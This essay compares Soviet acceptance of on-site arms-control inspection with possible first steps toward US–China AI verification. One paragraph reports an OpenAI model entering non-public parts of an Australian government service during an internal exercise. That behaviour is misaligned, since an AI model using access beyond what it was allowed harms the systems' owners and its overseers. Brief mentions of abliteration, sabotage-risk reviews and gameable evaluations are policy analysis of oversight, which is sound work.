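| Soviet plan to open seabed installations | The same for both | The United States, which had more equipment there |
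| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | The same for both | The Soviet Union, which alone had an active programme |
| Ten seismic stations each | The same for all three | Britain, because of its small territory |

The burden of inspection in Antarctica was uneven partly by Soviet choice. Kokeyev and Androsov write that the Soviet Union, like many other states, was not very enthusiastic about inspecting because everyone was observing the treaty. They date the first Soviet inspection to early 1989, when a team examined 15 stations belonging to 14 states and found no violations.

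Moscow therefore tolerated unequal burdens when they were light, as in Antarctica, or when it wanted something in return, as in 1976, but objected to them when the subject was its missiles. Coe and Vaynman reach a similar result when they extend their model to two states that can both arm and inspect. The agreement fails if either side finds the exposure too dangerous, even if the terms are equal. Reciprocity may still have helped Soviet leaders defend an agreement at home, and it protected them from appearing to submit to foreign supervision.

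### What so few cases can show

Six agreements are too few to decide among seven explanations, and the features that might explain Soviet acceptance tend to occur together. Antarctica was remote, outside Soviet territory and of little military use, so Soviet acceptance of inspection there cannot show which of these mattered most. The cases were also not independent. American negotiators based their first proposal for Moon visits on the Antarctic Treaty, and some of the same Soviet diplomats worked on several agreements.

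The refusals are imperfect evidence too. Moscow had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have fixed its forces at a lower level than America's. Coe and Vaynman also report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Such refusals are weak evidence of what Moscow would have accepted in a more serious proposal.

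Soviet offers need similar caution. In *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from his memoirs published in Time, the defector Arkady Shevchenko recalled asking Gromyko how to explain a reversal of the Soviet position. Gromyko replied that no explanation was necessary, because the main objective was the decision's "tremendous political effect". Shevchenko had broken with the government he was describing, but his story suggests that Moscow sometimes made proposals for their political effect. Records of its private discussions of inspection are much harder to find than American ones.

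The 1974 treaty on weapons tests and the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions are the most similar pair of cases, so comparing them can be useful. The same Soviet leadership negotiated both, and both limited each explosion on Soviet territory to 150 kt. Moscow accepted observers at the sites of peaceful explosions but signed no provision for them at its weapon test sites.

Low military value cannot explain this difference, because peaceful and weapons charges worked in the same way. Territory and parity cannot explain it either. The remaining explanations are that an engineering site held fewer weapons secrets than a test site, and that Moscow needed observers to fire large groups of charges but could keep testing weapons without them. Both reasons applied to the same explosions, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

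## Did the exceptions lead to wider inspection?

In June 1990 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors visit its weapon test sites on much the same terms as the sites of its peaceful explosions, which ended the difference between the two test treaties. By then foreign officers could inspect military exercises as far east as the Urals, and American inspectors were working at Soviet missile bases.

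Inspection may have spread because both governments had learned from the small agreements how to run inspections, and Moscow had become less afraid of them. If so, Soviet consent should have widened gradually before 1985, and later negotiators should have reused earlier texts, instruments and people. Alternatively, those agreements may have led to very little, and inspection may have spread because new leaders took over in 1985 and changed the policy. In that case, there should be little trend before 1985 and a sharp break soon after.

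### Antarctica as a pilot

Several delegations hoped in 1959 that the Antarctic Treaty would influence disarmament in other places. Argentina's delegation spoke of its "principles and precedents of historical significance" (Musto 2019, *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*). Herman Phleger expected the treaty to provide practical experience of inspection. He also told Congress that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the treaty but kept demanding verified arms control elsewhere.

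The Eisenhower administration at first did not want to commit itself in Antarctica to rules that it might oppose elsewhere. It liked the continent's isolation because an agreement there seemed unlikely to affect wider disarmament talks, "either favorably or unfavorably". Soviet leaders may well have reasoned the same way. If so, Antarctica was easy to open to inspection because it was isolated, which also made it a poor trial for inspection elsewhere.

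Later negotiators copied the Antarctic Treaty's prohibitions more faithfully than its right of access. The Outer Space Treaty repeats the bans on military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapon tests in nearly identical words, and both Soviet and American officials cited the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent for the seabed. But the Soviet Union weakened the right of access on the Moon, and the United States weakened it on the seabed, so Soviet secrecy was not the only obstacle to wider inspection.

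Some diplomats and journalists also credited the Antarctic Treaty with creating the confidence that led to the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is hard to confirm. The test ban has no inspectors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards grew out of the IAEA's own rules. Latin American diplomats, who banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, dismissed the Antarctic agreement as one for a land "of eternal snow".

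Two decades of harmless visits to Soviet polar stations do not appear to have been enough to change Soviet attitudes in other negotiations. A year after the long American tour of 1983, Soviet negotiators still insisted that a state suspected of hiding chemical weapons could keep inspectors out. Soviet military exercises were opened to inspection only by the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, almost 27 years after the Antarctic Treaty was signed.

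### The two explosions of 1988

The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions more plausibly led to wider inspection. Soviet officials who had worked on it went on to the test-ban talks of 1977–80. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the three governments in those talks planned a separate document on inspection procedures, listing the inspectors' rights and functions. The 1976 protocol contained a similar list. The talks broke down before the document was ready.

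The unratified treaties of 1974 and 1976 became useful again in 1986, as a place to start when the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on a full test ban. Gorbachev wanted an immediate end to all nuclear tests and had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985. The moratorium lasted more than 18 months, during which the United States carried out 26 explosions. At the Reykjavik summit the Soviet side proposed moving towards a full ban in stages, and the two governments later agreed that the first stage would be to improve the verification of the two treaties so that both could ratify them.

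The United States wanted to measure yields with CORRTEX, the cable system from Los Alamos, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic stations. When full negotiations opened in Geneva in November 1987, the two sides decided to try both methods on real explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Specialists visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and the foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement at the Moscow summit that spring.

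The agreement provided for two explosions of 100 to 150 kt, one in Nevada on 17 August and the other at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each country could measure both. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the US Air Force preparing 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*, the Nevada explosion cost $25 million and was meant only to demonstrate the instruments.

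Measurements taken close to an explosion can be used to correct estimates made from far away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cable measurement gave a yield of 120 kt and distant seismic stations gave 180 kt. Analysts could then multiply their later seismic estimates for that site by two thirds, at least for tests in similar rock. One explosion is weak evidence for such a correction, so the negotiators agreed that each side could use cables to measure at least two of the other's weapon tests a year for the first five years, and normally one a year after that.

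In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), President Reagan said he also hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept the routine use of CORRTEX.

"We have never seen Soviet yields before," one of the Americans told the Los Angeles Times, adding that the rock cores were their first Soviet geological data. The 1974 treaty provided for such an exchange but was still not in force. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the work as the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to meet and cooperate.

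Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said that personal contact with American physicists had mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, remembered an American at Semipalatinsk who could no longer imagine how their countries could start a war with each other. Both men enjoyed the work and may exaggerate its effect, but their recollections support the idea that working together on verification builds confidence. They also suggest that the agreements signed but not used in the 1970s had built very little confidence between Soviet and American scientists.

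### The protocols of 1990

The Soviet delegation proposed monitoring all peaceful explosions. It wanted to revise the 1976 protocol rather than write a new one, and argued that this could be done without waiting for the experiment. The delegations had a provisional text by September 1989, and the governments signed it in June 1990, formally as a replacement for the old protocol.

According to NTI's *PNE Treaty*, the new thresholds let the other side inspect the site of any peaceful explosion with a planned yield above 35 kt, and use cables to measure the shock wave of any with a planned yield above 50 kt.

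| Planned yield | 1976 protocol | 1990 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 kt | No right to visit | No right to visit |
| Over 35 and up to 50 kt | No right to visit | Inspection by right |
| Over 50 and up to 100 kt | No right to visit | Inspection or cable measurement by right |
| Over 100 and up to 150 kt | Observers if both sides agreed | Inspection or cable measurement by right |
| Groups over 150 kt | Observers by right, who could measure each charge | Each charge measured, under procedures agreed beforehand |

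The rules changed most for single explosions, which the Americans could now measure directly without Soviet consent. But most charges in the Soviet programme had been too small to be inspected even under the stricter protocol. Neither country has carried out a peaceful explosion since the treaty entered into force, and neither has used the right to measure one.

The 1990 protocol, as printed in the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, keeps much of the old text, including the formula for minimum depth and the main deadlines of 180, 150 and 60 days before the host places the charges. It also keeps the 90-day delay after a change of plan that requires more checking, and the visiting side still has a year to ask questions. The protocol still calls the visitors "designated personnel", but now openly defines part of their work as "on-site inspection".

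The parallel protocol for weapon tests has the same thresholds of 35 kt for inspection and 50 kt for cable measurement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). This is the best evidence that a small agreement led to a larger one, because Moscow first accepted the method for engineering projects and later allowed it at its weapon test sites.

### Stockholm and the new leadership

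The timing is much harder to explain without the new leaders. The history in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) goes straight from the SALT agreements, which relied on national technical means, to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. The INF Treaty abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other's missile bases. Co-author Nikolai Sokov helped negotiate it for the Soviet Foreign Ministry.

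Kokeyev and Androsov also place the turning point after 1985. In January 1986 the Soviet government declared that it would accept on-site inspection of arms cuts and was ready to agree on any other verification measure. The record of the next two years largely supports their dating.

The first result came at the Stockholm conference, where 35 countries had been negotiating since January 1984 on ways to reduce the risk of surprise attack in Europe. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* describes a Politburo meeting on 26 June 1986 to which Gorbachev, against normal protocol, invited the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, opposed on-site inspection, but Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. In late August Akhromeyev went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection.

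Kosaka draws on a memoir that Grinevsky wrote with an American negotiator, Lynn Hansen, and negotiators tend to give themselves a large part in their memoirs. Records of what Western governments expected at the time are perhaps better evidence. That June, British officials were drafting a compromise that would have made concessions on inspection, and their West German colleagues were ready to replace inspection with better arrangements for observing exercises. Both governments had long experience of Soviet diplomacy. If they had seen Moscow moving steadily towards inspection, they are unlikely to have prepared to give it up weeks before Moscow agreed.

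Under the final agreement, each country had to accept up to three inspections a year. The Soviet Union had offered the same number under a test ban in 1960, which the West thought far too few. In Stockholm, three was a concession to the West because the alternative was one or two. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had for the first time accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory.

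Gorbachev's arrival did not by itself lead the Soviet Union to accept wider inspection. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that he had no concrete plan at first and that Gromyko kept to the old policy while he remained foreign minister. Gromyko's successor, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave negotiators more freedom, but even after the declaration of January 1986 Soviet diplomacy changed little in practice. Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky had to work together to overcome opposition from the army and the KGB. Hotta also rejects the idea that the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was decisive. So the change came in the summer of 1986, after more than a year of argument that might have ended differently.

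### What later negotiators reused

Many of the same people worked on the earlier exceptions and the later, wider inspection agreements. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes a powerful group in Moscow after Brezhnev's death that favoured arms control, including Gromyko, Akhromeyev, the diplomat Georgi Korniyenko and a corps of professional negotiators. This continuity must have helped with the drafting. But working on the small agreements evidently did not persuade those with the most experience of them to support wider inspection. Gromyko had dealt with most of the earlier exceptions without concluding that inspection should be extended, and Akhromeyev, though he wanted arms talks, still opposed inspectors in June 1986.

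The texts and instruments of 1990 clearly derive from those of 1976, but this influence is limited to nuclear explosions. The Stockholm rules have other origins. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, traces such measures to the European custom of inviting foreign officers to watch manoeuvres, to inspections in Germany after the First World War, and to the military liaison missions there after the Second. When the Stockholm negotiators discussed whose aircraft would carry the inspectors, the Eastern side feared espionage, much as Soviet negotiators had feared bugged instruments in 1976. The Stockholm negotiators settled on a vague phrase about mutual agreement, and nothing suggests that anyone consulted the 1976 solution.

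Private scientists opened another route to inspection. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, ran a joint project to show that seismic stations could verify a ban on all but small nuclear tests. The test-ban talks of the late 1970s had produced no such stations. Thomas Cochran, who led the project with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, discusses its origins in an interview by Hughes in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*.

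By 1990 the older treaty also relied on arrangements made for newer agreements. Under its new protocol, the two governments send notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed in 1987 to set up. The United States had created the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out the INF inspections, and in August 1990 the agency's director briefed the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee on preparations for the new test protocols.

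The 1976 agreement therefore seems to have saved the negotiators of 1987–90 some work, but to have done little to make Moscow willing to admit inspectors. If Gorbachev had lost the argument in the Politburo, the protocol would probably have remained unused, as it had for the previous ten years. Without the protocol, the test-site rules might have taken somewhat longer to write, but inspection of exercises and missile bases would have changed little.

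The idea that small inspections build trust was barely tested, however. Before 1985 foreign inspectors had entered Soviet sites only in Antarctica, far from the soldiers and weapons designers who most distrusted inspectors. Kokeyev and Androsov regret that the two sides never began regular test-ban inspections in the 1960s, because both would have gained a great deal of experience. Those inspections would have given the General Staff experience that visits to Antarctic stations such as Mirny did not, but it is impossible to know whether this would have changed Soviet policy sooner.

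## Where AI might offer a similar beginning

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and neither is known to have admitted the other's inspectors to an AI laboratory or data centre. One way to change this would be to start with a limited inspection arrangement that both could accept before they agree on anything more sensitive. The Soviet cases suggest looking for a place where inspectors can find what they need without learning much else, and where the host gains something it could get only by admitting them.

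### Who could look inside in late 2026

Several governments have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member. That month, some members jointly tested Llama 3.1, a model that the American company Meta had published for anyone to download. Such tests compare the institutes' methods, and nobody needs permission to examine a published model.

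Private reviewers have had deeper access. In November 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent assessment of the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The assessment used internal data.

Earlier reviews show the limits of such access. METR (2026) received the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, while the public received a redacted version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey, and that METR had seen some of this evidence only through other joint work.

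This is managed access, much like the rule the US Navy wanted in 1961 to keep inspectors away from its classified papers. It works because Anthropic consents and readers trust METR. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American reviewer's summary of evidence withheld by an American company. METR also acknowledged, after its first review of this kind, that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Rival governments would have to plan for that possibility from the start.

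On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The full text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits developers to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so a reluctant developer could probably decide for itself. A firmer passage promises independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

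The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States and China did not. None of these three kinds of access lets either country check the other.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). The proposal left out American export controls on AI chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This made it easier to accept, because those controls are among the sharpest AI disputes between the two countries.

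Within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up both the channel and a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff article, quotes their separate announcements. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November", while China called it an AI dialogue and promised the exchange "in November".

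Bessent said before the November summit that the two countries would share testing methods in the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel, which incidents would require a warning, or how the other side should respond to one. Bessent also expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release, a subject missing from China's public summary.

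Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

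Rivalry of this kind does not rule out an agreement. Moscow signed the Outer Space Treaty while testing a system for bombing the United States from orbit. So far, however, the American and Chinese governments have promised each other information without granting any right to check it.

### Five possible entry points

Each of the five arrangements below would go somewhat further, or would prepare the two governments to do so. They differ most in how much they could prove.

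| Arrangement | What the other side would see | Main secret at risk | Who would carry more of the burden | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of published models | Test methods and results | Test questions about weapons | Roughly equal | Whether both sides measure danger alike |
| Shared incident reports | Whatever the sender reports | Security flaws | The more honest side | That the sender admits an incident |
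| Visits to declared data centres | Buildings, power supply and chips | Chip stocks, models and customers' data | China in secrets, the United States in number of sites | Whether the site matches its declaration |
| Trial of monitoring equipment | Signals from a small test system | Weaknesses in the equipment | Roughly equal | Whether the equipment works |
| Rules for computing in orbit | Size, orbit and solar panels | Functions of military satellites | Whoever launches most | An upper limit on computing power |

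### Testing a model that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can no longer control who examines it. An American and a Chinese laboratory could download the same file, compare digital fingerprints to confirm that their copies match, and run the same tests without entering each other's buildings.

The comparison could be quite exact. Suppose both laboratories put the same 400 dangerous requests to a model that helps with about 10 percent of them. Chance would usually move each result by no more than three percentage points, and the two results would rarely differ by more than about four. If one laboratory reported 10 percent and the other 20 percent, they must have set up the model differently or disagreed about what counts as help. They could find out which by exchanging the model's answers.

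The Paris declaration also raises the removal of safeguards from published models, known as abliteration. Any user with enough skill can do this, so a joint test should include both the original model and a copy with its safeguards removed.

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to cover the steps where most amateurs fail, so its questions would reveal those steps and be dangerous in themselves. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall and colleagues, gives tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities as an example of safety work that could leak security information to a partner. The paper weighs four areas of technical safety research against four risks of cooperating with a rival, and finds shared protocols and research on verification more promising. The two governments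 could therefore begin with less sensitive questions, such as whether a model stops when told to or lies about the work it has done.

A joint test would carry as little military risk as inspection in Antarctica, and the planned exchange of testing methods gives the idea some official support. But it would prove nothing about the models that companies keep private, which worry rivals most. It would resemble the IAEA's training courses at the Novo-Voronezh power station, where foreign inspectors practised on simulated records. Soviet officials grew used to having inspectors on site, and American and Chinese testers might likewise learn to work together.

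### Reporting accidents

The alert channel is the only one of the five that the two governments have agreed on, at least in principle. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that they still have no shared criteria for when to warn each other about an incident. Without them, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

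In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally. If a model had done the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the company had lost control of it or the American government had sent it.

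A quick warning could help them decide, but to make it useful, the sender has to identify the affected systems and explain how the model got in. A hostile recipient would then know which defences had failed and could exploit them before anyone repaired the fault. The sender might reasonably share the time of the incident, the network addresses and the steps taken to stop the model, but withhold the method of entry until it had fixed the flaw.

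Incident reports alone are poor evidence of how safe a country's laboratories are. If one country has two serious incidents in a year and reports both, while another has ten and reports only two, their records look identical. If the first country then reports a third incident, its record looks worse, even though its government has been more honest.

Reports of incidents that cross a border are easier to check, because the victim has its own records. If Chinese operators logged five intrusions by American models and Washington had reported only three, Beijing could ask about the other two. This would work somewhat like national technical means, with each side using what it can observe at home. It would not help with an accident that stayed inside a laboratory.

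The 1976 protocol on peaceful nuclear explosions gave the other side a year to ask questions about each explosion, and the treaty it accompanied created a commission to discuss disputes. An American–Chinese channel on AI could follow this example, with a short deadline for the first warning and a longer one for answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he expects distrust to hinder this.

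### Visiting declared data centres

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Each government could declare some civilian or publicly funded data centres and let the other's inspectors choose which to visit. The Soviet safeguards agreement of 1985 worked similarly, in that Moscow listed facilities and the IAEA chose which to inspect.

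Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. Inspectors could begin by accounting for chips as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, checking records of deliveries and removals against their own count of the stock.

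The inspectors could also compare the declared number of chips with the site's power use. If a host declares 20,000 chips, and each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site should draw about 28 megawatts. A meter reading of 45 megawatts would leave 17 unexplained, enough for about 12,000 more chips. Other computers in the same building might innocently account for the difference, but the inspectors would know to ask about it.

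Inspectors could not see what the chips were being used for, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model to break into computers. It is just as hard to see where the user is, since the user does not have to be near the machine. For that reason, the American restrictions of November 2026 cover chips in other countries' data centres whose computing power is rented by Chinese customers.

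The location of a large data centre is rarely secret, since satellites can photograph the building and its power lines. In this it resembles a missile silo of the SALT period, whose position both sides knew, more than a Soviet bomber base of 1955. Its contents are more sensitive. Washington would learn from a count of the chips in Chinese data centres how well its export controls were working and how far Chinese chipmakers had progressed. Bessent told CNBC that China was probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, Beijing has the same reason to refuse a count that Khrushchev had to refuse Open Skies. If he is wrong, Beijing may prefer that Washington keep believing China is behind.

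American companies would object too, because most large American data centres are private and their owners promise customers that outsiders will not enter. Listing only publicly funded sites would spare these companies, but it could revive the Soviet complaint of 1984 about unequal treatment of state and private industry. Some public sites are also sensitive, since several of the largest American government supercomputers serve the nuclear weapons laboratories. University computing centres would be a safer place to start.

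The first four Soviet agreements applied only to places outside Soviet territory. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a data centre in a third country where American and Chinese companies both rent machines. Inspectors there would see little of either country's industry, but they could practise counting chips and reading meters, and both sides could learn which requests cause trouble.

### A trial on a few chips

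Instruments could check some of the things that visiting inspectors cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, some built into the chips, some using separate devices, and some relying on people, such as whistleblowers. The separate devices include taps on the cables between chips and sensors that measure physical signals such as electrical power.

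One method in the report is to run part of a job again. The host divides the record of its computing into segments and seals them so that it cannot change them later. Inspectors then choose segments at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them and compares the results. If *f* is the share of false segments and *n* the number checked, then

*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

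If 5 percent of the segments are false, checking 60 gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Inspectors would see only a small part of the work, and the trusted computer could report whether the segments matched without revealing the model to them.

This does not catch a job that the host never recorded. Power sensors help, because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones. If the sensors show chips working hard through a night for which the host recorded nothing, the inspectors have found a gap in the records. A cable tap could then show whether the chips had been exchanging the heavy traffic typical of training a large model.

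The two governments could try this on perhaps sixteen chips in a neutral country, running a published model so that nothing valuable was on the machines. They would take turns as host and inspector. The host would try to run a hidden job, and the inspectors would try to detect it and to extract a secret the host had planted in the system, such as a long random number. The trial would measure both the chance of detecting a hidden job and the risk of exposing a secret, which have to be in balance before a host can accept inspectors.

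A small trial would leave much doubt. If inspectors failed to extract the secret in all 20 attempts, the true chance of a leak could still be as high as one in seven. The two sides would need hundreds of attempts before trusting the equipment near a valuable model. Engineers would also have to show that it worked on thousands of chips as well as on sixteen.

China and the United States would each have reason to fear a hidden function in a device made by the other. The 1976 protocol addressed this kind of fear by providing for two identical sets of instruments, one of which the host could take apart. The same approach would work for a cable tap. It would be less reassuring for a feature built into a chip, because billions of transistors are very hard to examine, so separate devices look like the better choice for a first trial.

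This seems the most promising of the five entry points. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 let Soviet and American scientists test their instruments on two real explosions before the governments settled the rules, and an AI trial could do the same for far less money. Bucknall and colleagues also consider verification research a suitable subject for rivals to work on together. A trial would reveal nothing about either country's AI programme, but without one neither government could responsibly rely on such equipment in a treaty.

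### Computing in orbit

Companies have begun to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight provides constant power. In 2025 a Chinese company launched twelve satellites meant to process data in orbit, and the American start-up Starcloud launched one with an advanced Nvidia chip. China and the United States might find it easier to agree on rules now than after either has built a large system, as the Soviet Union and the United States did for the Moon in 1967.

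Inspectors could estimate how many chips a satellite can power from the size of its solar panels, without boarding it. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, and solar panels might turn 300 of those into electricity. A satellite with one megawatt of power would therefore need about 3,300 square metres of panels, or a square nearly 60 metres on each side. By the figures used for the data centre, one megawatt is enough for about 700 chips. Telescopes and radars on the ground could measure such a structure, and governments could add up the panels on a group of smaller satellites.

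A simple rule could require each country to announce the power supply and general purpose of every computing satellite before launch. Observers would check the announced power against the visible solar panels. This would give them an upper limit on the computing in orbit, but a military satellite that used a few chips to choose targets would look like many others.

Anything more intrusive would face old problems. The Outer Space Treaty gives nobody the right to visit a satellite, and Moscow refused pre-launch inspections in the early 1960s. A spacecraft that comes close enough to examine another could also damage it. If the United States continued to launch more satellites than China, it would probably bear more of the burden of inspection and might resist for that reason.

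Such rules are easy to write because little is at stake, but this also limits their value. While nearly all large AI systems remain on the ground, either government would learn little about the other from even a perfect count of the chips in orbit. The rules would be worth having mainly if orbital data centres became large, and by then the owners might want to weaken them.

### Chips that serve both purposes

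The main objection to all these schemes is that the same chips and models serve civilian and military ends. Jane Vaynman, who co-developed the theory that weighs detection against exposure, examined the general problem of dual-use technology with Tristan Volpe in 2023. *Dual Use Deception* starts from the observation that almost all technology has both kinds of use to some degree. Every modern arms control agreement limits something with some civilian value, so dual use cannot by itself make agreement impossible.

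Two features matter more in their account. The first is how easily an inspector can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. If they look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more a close examination exposes that has nothing to do with the agreement. An agreement is therefore very hard to reach when the two versions look alike and the technology is in wide use.

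With AI, too, civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and inspection could reveal more than it needs to. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an attacker exploit them, and the chips that train it don't have to be modified for either use. Banks, hospitals, laboratories and armies can all rent computing time in the same data center. An inspector who looked closely enough to establish what the machines were for would learn about many of their other users.

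The objection fits the five candidates well. Tests of published models and rules for orbit are safe because they don't come near anything secret, but for the same reason they reveal little about the most powerful systems. Data centre visits could reveal more, and each government has more to fear from them. Anthropic's sabotage report shows a similar difficulty within one country, since METR could read all of it and the public could not. Antarctica was unusual because free access let inspectors answer the question that mattered there, which was whether anyone had built a base.

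The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be a particularly hard place to begin. Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. To verify it, a foreign observer would have to watch officers make decisions inside a command post, one of the most secret places a state has. Even there, the observer might not be able to tell whether an officer who approved a strike had considered it or simply accepted the machine's advice.

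### Limiting a quantity

The negotiators of 1974–76 faced a similar problem, because a nuclear charge for digging a canal worked the same way as a warhead. They limited the yield of both, so observers did not have to examine a charge to find out what it was for.

An AI agreement could likewise limit an amount of computing, whatever its purpose. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

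*operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds*

For example, a site with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of capacity, would carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If an agreement required observers for any run above 10²⁶ operations, the site would need about 290 days of continuous work to reach the threshold. Inspectors who knew the number and type of chips could therefore rule out a run above the threshold in the first nine months without reading any code, provided that the site was not working with others and could not use its chips more efficiently.

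The agreement could also scale its requirements to the size of a run, as the 1976 protocol did for explosions. A small run might require only a notice, a larger one might require some data about the site, and the largest might require instruments on the chips. Most ordinary commercial work would then avoid inspection, as most Soviet engineering explosions would have under the protocol.

This answers only part of the dual-use objection. Inspectors no longer need to distinguish civilian work from military work, but even a count of chips reveals something about a country's industry. The comparison with explosions also fails in three ways.

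- A kiloton always has the same energy, but researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubled every year, a limit would after three years permit a model that had originally needed eight times as much. The parties would have to revise the number regularly, and each revision would reopen the negotiation.
- A developer could divide one run among several sites. The 1976 treaty dealt with the same trick by defining a group explosion in seconds and kilometres. An AI agreement would need its own definition, perhaps based on how much data the sites exchange, and developers would look for ways around it.
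- Seismic stations on other continents can record a large underground explosion. Chips in an undeclared building send out no such signal, and a government would have to find them through satellite photographs, electricity use and records of chip sales. A limit on declared sites is only as good as the search for undeclared ones.

These weaknesses make a computing limit harder to verify than the yield limit was, though probably still easier than any rule about what AI is for. A trial on a few chips would test the instruments needed to verify a computing limit, which is another reason to start with the trial.

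Another advantage of the 1976 procedure, which AI so far lacks, was that delay hurt the side that wanted the explosions. The United States might create a similar incentive by selling China advanced chips on condition that monitoring equipment came with them, much as safeguards followed Soviet heavy water to India. But Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few chips even of the H200, the best Nvidia model they could get with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. While that remains so, chip sales would probably not get Washington much access.
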